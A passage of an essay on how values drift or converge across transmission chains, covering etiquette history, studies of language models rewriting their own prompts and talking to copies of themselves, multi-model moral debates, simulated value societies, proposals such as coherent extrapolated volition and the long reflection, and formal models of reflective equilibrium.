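Some chains of values are centuries old. In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols used *On Good Manners for Boys*, a guide by the Renaissance scholar Erasmus, to study why some rules of etiquette survive while others disappear. According to Morin's *When does psychology drive culture?* (2011), one group judged from a checklist whether each act Erasmus forbade would cause "core disgust", a basic form of disgust that many psychologists think is similar across cultures. A second group judged whether each rule was still part of the etiquette they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, while most of the others had not.

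Nichols argues that people remember information better if it provokes strong emotions, so they are more likely to enforce a rule against something disgusting and pass it on. The sociologist Norbert Elias had instead explained the history of manners by arguing that Europeans gradually became easier to disgust. On Nichols's account, their sensitivity stayed the same and the rules slowly came to fit it, much as a chain of learners drifts towards a fixed prior.

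However, the people who judged the rules were at the end of the chain. Someone who grew up with a rule against spitting at the table may find spitting more disgusting because of the rule. The checklist reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

More recent evidence only partly fits Nichols's account. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Norms were more permissive overall than in data from twenty years earlier, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Disgust might explain the stricter attitude to vulgar acts, but probably not to inconsiderate ones. Societies with a more individualistic morality were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, so the dispositions that shape these norms seem to differ between cultures.

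Morin points out that Nichols could detect the effect of disgust only because centuries had passed. A few years after Erasmus's guide appeared, his fame would probably have hidden the effect, since the book went through 130 editions. Morin suggests that universal psychology has most influence on long, narrow chains, which pass through many people who each reach only a few others. The Kwaio of the Solomon Islands, for example, kept their belief in ancestral spirits for some two thousand years in small, scattered settlements. That belief consists of little beyond what people find intuitive. Christian missionaries on the coast could spread the much more puzzling doctrine that God is both three and one, because they taught people by the hundreds and had institutions to store and repeat it. Institutions may be able to preserve an unintuitive value in the same way.

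### From advice to prohibition

Transmission can also change how strict a norm is. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) showed that a group which at first considers an act inadvisable can come, over generations, to consider it forbidden and worthy of punishment. This might happen because advice and prohibition can look alike to a newcomer, who sees only that people avoid the act and discourage others from it. If so, a prohibition could arise without anyone finding a new reason for it.

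The endpoint in this case differs from the starting value in a consistent direction. Similarly, when people retell stories along a chain, morally good content survives more accurately than neutral or morally bad content. But that result concerns what people remember and repeat, which may differ from what they approve of.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Researchers can use language models to run many chains of values from the same starting point. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. When it adopted a version, it also left its successor a message about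 what had changed.

There were three instructions: one with no goal, one for the model to make itself happier, and one for it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for a total of 54 runs, and normally ended a run after 20 versions if the model had not already stopped.

| Model | Stopped with no goal | Stopped when asked to be happier | Stopped when asked to be better | Average number of versions |
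|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.0 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. This is true of the two Claude models, which always stopped, and of GPT-4o, which stopped in only 11% of its runs. But the instruction mattered a great deal for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. The models also differed in how often they rejected their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of them and GPT-4o only 4%.

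Longer runs did not necessarily make more progress. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions without it stopping. In one step, the output described a "remarkable evolution" after the model had changed labels such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and left the structure as it was. To test whether such changes mattered, Stroganov had the models compare answers written under an old prompt and its replacement, without telling them which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in any of its 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, answers under the old prompts were preferred eight times and answers under the new ones three times.

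Honesty, clarity and curiosity were the three values that appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. They were already in the first version, so the models did not discover them through long reflection. Later versions tended to add adaptability, safety and care. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point removed its references to honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

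The final prompts differed only moderately between models. Stroganov grouped words for values into families and measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of families they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Two prompts that each mention four families and share three, for example, have an overlap of 0.6. The average overlap was 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. Most of the agreement is therefore common to all six models, perhaps because their developers trained them all to be assistants.

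Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. This is close to the independent check that the Bayesian theory requires, but the comparison relies on keywords, so it may partly reflect the words each model tends to use.

The instruction strongly affected what the prompts were about. The models mentioned the user in 99% of their prompts when asked to be better, but in only 31% when asked to be happier. GPT-5.1 filled its happiness prompts with permissions, such as being allowed to feel glad, and one prompt grew to 2,813 words. One of Gemini's happiness runs had a few recurring characters, including a Weaver, a Gardener and a Prism. Each new character criticised the one before, and the main ones came back every four or five versions. This resembles the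 cycles in chains of paraphrases, although the wording changed each time.

These runs can't show whether the starting value matters, because they all started from nothing. Starting a run with a prompt that praises obedience or revenge would better test whether the models return to honesty and curiosity. The two Claude models stopped so early that their runs provide little evidence about long chains. All these results concern the text of the prompts, not how the models act, so a model could keep the word "honesty" through a hundred versions without becoming more or less honest.

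### Copies in conversation

A conversation between two copies of one model, which researchers call self-play, is also a chain, since each reply becomes material for the next. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy in favour and the other against. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content, so that similar replies lie close together. The different models' debates began in much the same region, but each model's debates ended in a region of their own.

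Their main statistic for this separation is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of two models, A and B, by the spread of A's own endpoints, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the numerator already includes the spread of both models, so the score equals

1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the two centres) / spread of A

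This exceeds 1 whenever B's endpoints vary. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models in the comparison scored below 2.

Other evidence is more convincing. When Ko and Geiping plotted the endpoints, different models' endpoints fell in different areas. Selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds, and the areas stayed distinct when neither copy had to take a side. The models also differed in their habits of conversation, according to another model's ratings of their replies. Grok 4.1 argued back the most, and on a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for comments on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5.

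Here the endpoint seems to depend more on the model than on the assigned role. The results are less informative about the starting point, because Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic before comparing the models. They measured how the models differ on the same topic, not whether the topic's influence eventually fades during a debate. They also mention Bricknell (2026), in which conversations with DeepSeek-V3 settled into several distinct clusters predictable from the input, so the starting point probably does matter for some models.

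Much of the difference between these regions is in style rather than values. To measure opinions, Ko and Geiping asked the models after every turn to rate their support for the claim under debate from 1 to 5. When the models were not assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support. Grok 4.1 was more supportive than Claude Haiku, which stayed below the midpoint. The models did not become steadily more extreme, as they might have if each copy had simply reinforced the other. But a general readiness to support claims on 20 topics is not itself a moral view.

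### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known endpoint of self-play is what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In 2025, the company reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards this state when left to talk freely. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The conversations began with philosophy, moved on to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols and a very small vocabulary.

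One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other just used. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as effusive as the first. A slight bias accumulated similarly in the chains of names for moving objects.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found the pattern in models from other developers too. Each of seven models held five conversations with a copy of itself. Every conversation opened with "Hello!" and ran for 60 messages under a prompt that left the models free to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B typically reached the spiritual phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude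 Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The outcome therefore depends on the model and not just its developer, since Anthropic made both Sonnet and Haiku. It probably depends on the instructions as well. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the endpoints differed in habits such as flattery, disagreement and comments on the conversation. The conversations between copies all had the same opening and prompt, so they don't show whether a different start would lead to a different outcome.

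Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether these conversations change a model's stated view of the world. Six of the models answered two questionnaires designed for people, first on their own and then with a finished conversation in their context. On their own, the models described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people do. With the conversation, their scores on all four scales moved closer to the human average. The models also became more likely to endorse moral relativism, determinism and the view that nature is conscious, and less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations.

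The prompt that opened the conversations had some effect by itself, but the full conversations changed more answers. Even so, the models may not have reasoned their way to these views. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, the unity of all things and boundless care, with no conversation, also made the models more inclined towards determinism, relative truth and a conscious nature. So text of this kind in a model's context may be enough to change its answers. The change also lasts only as long as the text stays there.

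Lopez-Sola and colleagues also measured behaviour and found that most models gave safe responses to harmful scientific requests more often after the conversations, especially Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The increase was larger after conversations that reached the bliss state, but those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest. A conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests to DeepSeek less successful, so the spiritual content may not have caused the change.

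Models' starting views seem to come partly from the later stages of training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings of how good, safe and alive the world is were about the same as people's before these stages, and lower on all three afterwards. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that developers can change the dispositions that later appear in a chain, perhaps without meaning to.

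### When different models argue

When two different models talk, each moves towards the other's endpoint, often by different amounts. For each topic, Ko and Geiping measured how far a model moved from the endpoint it reached in self-play (talking to itself) towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way and Claude Haiku 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. The two models' endpoints were on average 24% closer together than in self-play.

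The models also moved sideways, in directions unrelated to their partner's endpoint, by 73% to 89% of the distance between the two models' endpoints, so a mixed pair doesn't simply settle at an average of what its members do alone. The measure somewhat exaggerates the partner's pull. If a model's self-play endpoint happens to lie far from its partner's, a new conversation will tend to end closer to the partner's even without any influence, and this effect is larger for models whose endpoints vary more.

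When Ko and Geiping assigned opposing sides to different models, how much the starting position influenced later opinions depended on the model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more neutral whichever side they had. In some cases, a GPT model assigned to oppose a claim came to support it, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) show in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* how much the order of speaking can matter when models judge everyday moral disputes. They took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the cases that had most divided commenters. Pairs of models decided who was to blame and explained why, continuing until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

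In one version of the experiment, both models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3% of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in fewer than 1% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude changed its verdict 28% of the time and Gemini 41%.

In the other version, the models took turns, so the second saw the first one's verdict before answering. The models agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently. First-round agreement was almost 90% when Claude went first, but only 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 often adopted a verdict it saw before giving its own, whereas Claude seems to have disagreed more often after seeing GPT-4.1's. In a mixed chain, the learners who are hardest to persuade have the most influence, and these debates suggest that the same model can be hard or easy to persuade depending on whether it has already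 given a verdict.

The instructions mattered too, but less than one might expect. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, but they did not end up agreeing more often. When told to convince their opponent, they changed their verdicts less. Under both instructions, GPT-4.1 was still less flexible than the other two when the models answered simultaneously.

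The models also converged in the values they cited. GPT-4.1 tended to appeal to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini tended to appeal to empathy and constructive dialogue. The overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, compared with 6% to 17% in debates without consensus. Shared values may have helped the models agree, but a model may also have accepted its opponent's verdict first and then adopted the opponent's reasons to justify it.

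### Societies of simulated people

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) used a language model to simulate about 1,200 characters based on participants in the World Values Survey. Each character had a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise security, to "self-expression" values. Each character had about six conversations, on topics such as unemployment benefits, retirement and water limits for farmers. After every conversation, the model added a summary to the character's memory, including any effect on the character's values.

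GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B each simulated the whole society. Another model then judged which values the characters had expressed. By the stricter of two standards, only 44% to 45% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's characters clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, and 32% of Gemma's did. After that, values drifted in only 2% of GPT-4o's characters, 4% of Gemini's and 6% of Gemma's.

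Someone who measured only drift would think that the simulations preserved people's values well. But the overall distribution changed a great deal:

| | Assigned at the start | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival values | 10% | 18% | 37% | 39% |
| Balanced on both scales | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |

Because so few characters drifted after their first two conversations, most of this change must have happened by then. Some combinations that were rare at the start, such as secular and survival values, also became more common, so the models did not simply push everyone towards a single view. Atif and colleagues attribute the distortion to tendencies the models acquired in training. The topics may also have contributed, since many concern jobs, income or access to resources, and almost any character who discusses these will talk about security.

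In all three models, the odds of expressing the wrong values were three to five times as high for characters told to speak persuasively as for the comparison group. Atif and colleagues suspect that a request to be persuasive leads the models to use generic arguments instead of the character's own.

Demographic details also seem to have made characters less likely to express their assigned values. When the researchers gave 82 characters only their values, without age, country, religion or occupation, the share who expressed those values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. The comparison is not exact because, unlike the original group, this smaller group covered all combinations of values evenly. Still, most of GPT-4o's characters now ended close to their assigned values. So a starting value can last through several conversations if the model expresses it in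 the first place.

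## Is moral reflection a chain of this kind?

Some proposals for humanity's future depend on where a very long process of moral reflection would end. Two of the best known would leave the most important choices to people who have thought about them much longer than anyone has yet.

### Two proposals

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI powerful enough to shape the future should aim to do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so box B is what he wants in Yudkowsky's sense.

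In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI works out what Fred would think with less hatred, it finds that his earlier wish would horrify him. Here the AI has to imagine Fred with different dispositions as well as more information.

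Yudkowsky saw that such predictions could go wrong. He used "spread" for cases where a person's future wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person today. A wish that present people find incomprehensible should rarely lead the AI to act, though it could more easily stop the AI from acting.

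Yudkowsky also wanted the method to be able to replace itself. The AI would use the first version to find out which method people want, then switch to that one. He wrote that different reasonable starting methods might lead to "different self-consistent attractors" or all end at the same point. He could accept several endpoints as long as each was a good place to live. He doubted that there was a single grand theory of morality to discover.

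The second proposal is the long reflection, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have advocated. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level and then think about what matters before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. The overview *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from "centuries (or more)", in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, to perhaps a million years, in an interview with MacAskill.

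In the interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, so people today probably make similar mistakes. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment, at least at first. If there is a correct moral view, MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with so much time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists.

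These writers describe the aim in different ways. Ord, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, wants people to reflect on "what we truly desire". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, speaks of "working out what is ultimately of value". If people's dispositions determined the endpoint, reflection might still show what they truly desire, but it could fail to find what is ultimately of value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* therefore considers accuracy as well as agreement. It asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good, and whether they would be motivated to pursue it.

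### The parts of the chain

A person who reflects for years can act as every learner in a transmission chain, as each participant did in the experiments with amoebae and rhythms. In a long reflection, each generation would be a new learner.

| Transmission chain | One person's reflection | A long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | The person at one stage of life | One generation of thinkers |
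| What passes on | Verdicts, principles and perhaps reasons | Books, laws, customs and AI systems |
| Bottleneck | Memory and notes | What a generation has time to study |
| Prior | What seems plausible before any argument | The same, including the effects of upbringing |
| Outside data | New facts, new experiences and other people's objections | The same, if they come from outside the society |

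What each stage passes to the next matters most. Suppose a woman decides at twenty that fishing is harmless because fish feel no pain. If she remembers this reason, she can drop her verdict when she learns that fish do feel pain. If she remembers only the verdict, she may take it as given and look for a principle that explains it. She might decide that only animals with close social bonds matter, apply this to other species, and later take those new verdicts as given too. This resembles the plain chain, because at each stage she infers a principle from examples her earlier self produced and fills the gaps with her sense of what is plausible.

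A person who keeps all her reasons as she reflects, with their proper weights, resembles a chain with posterior passing, so her beliefs do not drift towards her prior at every step. But without fresh evidence, a perfect record would leave her beliefs exactly where they were, including any mistakes she started with.

Notes can also mislead her if she forgets which reasons she has already counted. If her reasons make a view 60% probable and she counts them again as new in each of the next ten years, she ends up 99% certain without having learned anything.

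### Which conditions does reflection meet?

The convergence theorem assumes that all evidence about the right hypothesis comes from the previous learner. Much moral reflection seems to fit this assumption, because it consists of judging new cases. A philosopher may invent hundreds of trolley cases, just as each new learner sees new rabbits and squirrels, but the judgments about those cases all come from people who already have moral dispositions.

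New facts can change a moral view, but they often change only how a value applies. The discovery that fish feel pain matters to someone who already cares about pain. New experiences may change the values themselves. Someone who has never been seriously ill may misjudge how bad pain is, and illness could correct this. MacAskill's suggestion that AI systems create new moral experiences is the part of his proposal closest to providing new data. But whether an experience is evidence about value depends on what makes moral claims true and whether people can detect it.

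The theorem also ignores that people who reflect often discover new consequences of beliefs they already hold. An ideal Bayesian learner sees every consequence of its beliefs at once, so it gains nothing by thinking longer. A real person might believe for years that distance makes no moral difference, and also that they have no duty to help strangers abroad, before noticing that these beliefs conflict. Noticing the conflict gives them a reason to change their mind, even though they have received no new data.

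A society with libraries can also go back to arguments that nobody has believed for centuries, so its next views need not depend only on its present ones, as they would in a Markov chain. We could treat the whole library as part of the state, but a library that only grows never returns to an earlier state, so the chain would have no stationary distribution to approach. How much this matters in practice depends on whether people use what they have kept. Kay's participants mostly ignored the original story, although they kept hearing it.

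People who reflect also usually look for the most convincing view, and few would choose among views in proportion to their probability. This makes them more like maximisers than samplers, so if the rest of the comparison held, we should expect long reflection to exaggerate their leanings.

### A reflector who changes

The theorem's learners all have the same prior, but reflection changes the person who reflects. Fred hopes to become less hateful, and if he succeeds, he will find different arguments convincing. Over thousands of years, education, technology and perhaps enhanced intelligence would change people far more. If such changes are slow, people's views may follow whatever dispositions they have at the time, and the endpoint then depends on what changes those dispositions.

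People may also become more settled as they reflect. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose someone hesitates between two rival moral views and has a chance *p*<sub>*n*</sub> of switching to the other view in round *n*. The probability that they hold their original view after *n* rounds is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − 2*p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − 2*p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If the chance of switching is always 0.2, this probability is 0.8 after one round and 0.503 after ten, so by then the starting point has almost no influence. If the chance is 0.2/*n*², it falls from 20% in the first round to 5% in the second and 0.2% in the tenth. The probability is then 0.74 after ten rounds and levels off at about 0.73 as reflection continues.

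The starting view has a lasting influence if the chances of switching add up to a finite total. With 0.2/*n*, they fall more slowly and the total grows without limit, so that influence eventually disappears. But this takes a long time, and the probability of holding the starting view is still 0.63 after ten rounds and 0.52 after a thousand. Chazelle and Wang's chains could keep their first hypothesis because their total was finite.

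If a person becomes less likely to switch views over time, both their starting view and their dispositions can influence where they end up. Suppose the second view appeals to them more, and at step *n* they have a 0.3/*n*² chance of switching to it and a 0.1/*n*² chance of switching back. They end up with the first view 60% of the time if they started with it, and 13% of the time if they started with the second. If the chances stayed at 0.3 and 0.1, the long-run chance of holding the first view would be 25% from either start.

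People's present values can also affect how those values change. Someone who values loyalty may choose loyal friends, read books that praise loyalty and come to value it more. Suppose a person starts with one argument for each of two views. In each round, they adopt a view with a probability equal to its share of the arguments, then find one new argument for it. Each view's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Nobody could predict the result from where the person started or how they reflect, because it depends on luck in the early rounds. Yudkowsky's "spread" covers such cases. The language models that rewrote their own instructions were subject to the same kind of feedback, since each new version affected how the next was written.

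In principle, we could test what determines the endpoint of reflection by having the same person reflect many times from each of several starting views. If the distribution of endpoints were the same for every starting view, the starting view would not matter. We could then give different people the same starting view. If their endpoints were distributed differently, the endpoint would depend on who was reflecting.

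If neither made a difference, the explanation would have to be something else, such as outside evidence, a shared disposition, or an instruction that everyone follows. A shared disposition can easily produce agreement, as it does with languages and rhythms. The convergence MacAskill hopes for would therefore be better evidence of a correct view if the people who converged had very different dispositions.

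### Models of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have run small versions of this experiment on computers, since nobody can run it with real people for thousands of years. They usually describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, an idea from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. This is a state in which principles and judgments about cases fit together after being adjusted to each other.

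Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this idea into a formal model. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. The reflector has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three criteria:

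score = *α*<sub>A</sub> × account + *α*<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + *α*<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply many sentences, and faithfulness is high if the reflector has kept their initial commitments. The score is a weighted average of these three measures. The reflector first picks the theory with the highest score given the current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops.

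In one example, the reflector begins with five judgments, numbered 3 to 7. Principle 1 implies judgments 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 6. Principle 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 but contradicts 4. Because the two principles do equally well, the model chooses between them at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the reflector first adopts principle 2 and keeps judgment 3 as an extra principle. They then reverse judgment 4, give up judgment 3 for the sake of a simpler theory, and end with principle 2 alone. With the other random choice, the same starting judgments would have led them to principle 1, with judgment 6 reversed and 7 given up. They would also have ended with principle 1 if they had rejected judgment 6 at the start.

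In this model, the weights and the fixed list of sentences and arguments together come closest to a prior. The weights determine how much the reflector will give up for a simpler theory, and the list limits what the reflector can think of. Faithfulness ties the result to the initial commitments. Even if its weight were zero, those commitments could still matter, because the reflector chooses their first theory to fit them.

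Once the process reaches a final state, it stays there, and that state is not always the best one available. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest possible score. Of these, 75% also reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. In runs that varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

Later simulations tested whether reflectors in this model converge, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments with two random starting points each. About half of the 26,000 cases led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those had only one possible result. But when both starting points for a set of arguments had a single possible result, the two results matched only 27% of the time.

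Reflection still brought them closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%. Another set of simulations covered every possible starting point, and with a typical set of arguments, 870 starting points led to only 22 endpoints. Even so, every sentence was accepted at some of these endpoints and its negation at others.

The sentences in these simulations had no content, so there was no truth about them to discover. The reflectors still came closer to agreement, especially when the model gave more weight to systematicity. Real people who all like simple theories might converge in the same way, and their agreement alone would not show that they had discovered any truth. It is hard to say how far this applies beyond the model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) tested four versions of the model and found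 that their behaviour depended too strongly on the setup to allow a general conclusion about their performance.

### When new cases keep coming

The reflectors in that model can see every sentence and argument from the beginning. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which reflectors consider one case at a time. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the reflector should accept or reject them.

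Suppose four features matter to whether someone may break a promise. A reflector's central case of acceptable promise-breaking is yes-yes-yes-no, and their tolerance is one feature, so their rule allows breaking a promise in any case that differs from the central one in at most one feature. They then consider the case no-yes-yes-yes and feel that breaking the promise is acceptable there too, but the rule excludes it because it differs in two features. They can ignore the intuition, come back to the case later, raise the tolerance or change the central case.

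Each choice leads to a different rule. If the reflector ignores the intuition, the rule still covers 5 of the 16 possible cases. If they raise the tolerance to two features, it covers 11. They could also move the central case to yes-yes-yes-yes or to no-yes-yes-no. Either move gives a rule that covers 5 cases, including the new one, but the two rules share only 2 cases.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten reflectors who did not talk to each other, using a process designed to bring every reflector to an equilibrium. When the ten began with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Groups that shared a starting rule agreed more, but they too tended to diverge as the number of intuitions grew, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule gave them another chance to do so.

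The groups came closest to agreement when they shared a starting rule, the order of the cases, the number of intuitions, a view of which features mattered most and a preferred way of resolving conflicts. Reflectors who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than those who mostly changed their central case, because they had fewer options. But some lowered the tolerance so far that they accepted no case.

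The researchers also tried intuitions with a pattern, so that reflectors felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. The pattern helped reflectors agree on a rule when only a few cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference once more than about a tenth did. More intuitions made reflectors diverge more even when the intuitions followed a pattern, whereas more evidence from the world brings learners together in a Bayesian chain with posterior passing.

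In this model, the starting rule acts much like a prior, because it decides every case about which the reflector has no intuition. The reflector's disposition also includes a preferred way of resolving conflicts. Chance matters too, since reflectors with the same rule and preference sometimes choose differently. Reflectors become more settled over time because they never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Each verdict therefore limits how they can change the rule later, so an early choice can have lasting effects.

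Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect reflectors who talked to each other would agree more often. They give the example of courts, where judges must follow earlier decisions on the same subject. This rule can lead judges to agree, but what they agree on may depend on which case happened to reach a court first.

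## Could reflection that returns to the reflector's priors still find moral truth?

If reflection ends wherever a person's dispositions lead, that alone does not show that the person is wrong. But a sceptic can argue that the person has no reason to think they are right:

1. Without fresh moral evidence, long reflection ends at views that depend on the reflector's own dispositions.
2. Those dispositions have causes, such as natural selection and upbringing, that have nothing to do with moral truth.
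3. The reflector would therefore be just as likely to end at these views if they were false.
4. So the fact that reflection ends there is no evidence that the views are true.

In the example with rabbits and squirrels, learners late in a long chain of samplers have language A 60% of the time, which is A's prior probability. If A is the true language, the thousandth learner is right exactly as often as someone who picked from the prior without listening to anyone. Maximisers exaggerate the prior, so they nearly always choose A, whether the true language is A or B.

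### The boat to Bermuda

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument that our moral dispositions have the wrong kind of cause. It targets realism about value in general, including moral realism. People almost everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite views would have left fewer descendants. In Street's account, natural selection influenced the judgments people make on reflection indirectly, by shaping more basic tendencies such as an urge to feed one's young. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered morality would probably be different too.

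Realists then have to explain how natural selection relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would arrive only by luck. Realists can instead propose that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks a simpler hypothesis explains our values better. On that hypothesis, the belief that one should return favours made our ancestors return them, which helped them survive and reproduce whether or not the belief was true.

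Someone might object that we can correct our evaluative judgments by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can only test them against other evaluative judgments, together with ordinary facts. If natural selection has distorted nearly all of our evaluative judgments, we would be using distorted judgments to correct one another.

Street's argument does not depend on a long transmission chain, since even a person who remembered every reason perfectly would have started from judgments shaped by selection rather than by moral truth. Her conclusion is also stronger than the sceptic's. She says that if selection had no relation to moral truth, most of our moral judgments are probably false, because there are so many possible judgments that selection was unlikely to hit on the true ones by chance. She makes all of this conditional on her evolutionary story being roughly correct.

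### Could our dispositions be a good guide anyway?

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can escape the dilemma whether a particular moral claim is true or false, though by a different route in each case. He concludes that evolution gives realists no new worries about moral knowledge.

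Pain is an example of how moral beliefs might come to match the truth without luck. Selection made injuries hurt, and it also made us think that pain is bad. If pain is bad because of how it feels, the same process gave us both the bad thing and the belief that it is bad. Street rejects the realist account of why pain is bad. A sceptic will also say that the argument assumes a moral truth in order to show that we can know one. And the argument covers little of morality, since it doesn't show whether selection made us good judges of promises or of how many people there should be.

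The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. Selection also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief, which many philosophers find absurd. However, selection would favour fairly accurate beliefs about predators because people who misjudged where a lion was were more likely to be eaten, and realists still need a comparable explanation for beliefs about fairness.

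### When coherence leads to the truth

Something like reflection can improve a language model's accuracy without new evidence. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly redo some of its answers with some of its other answers shown as examples. Nobody told it which answers were correct. In the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds.

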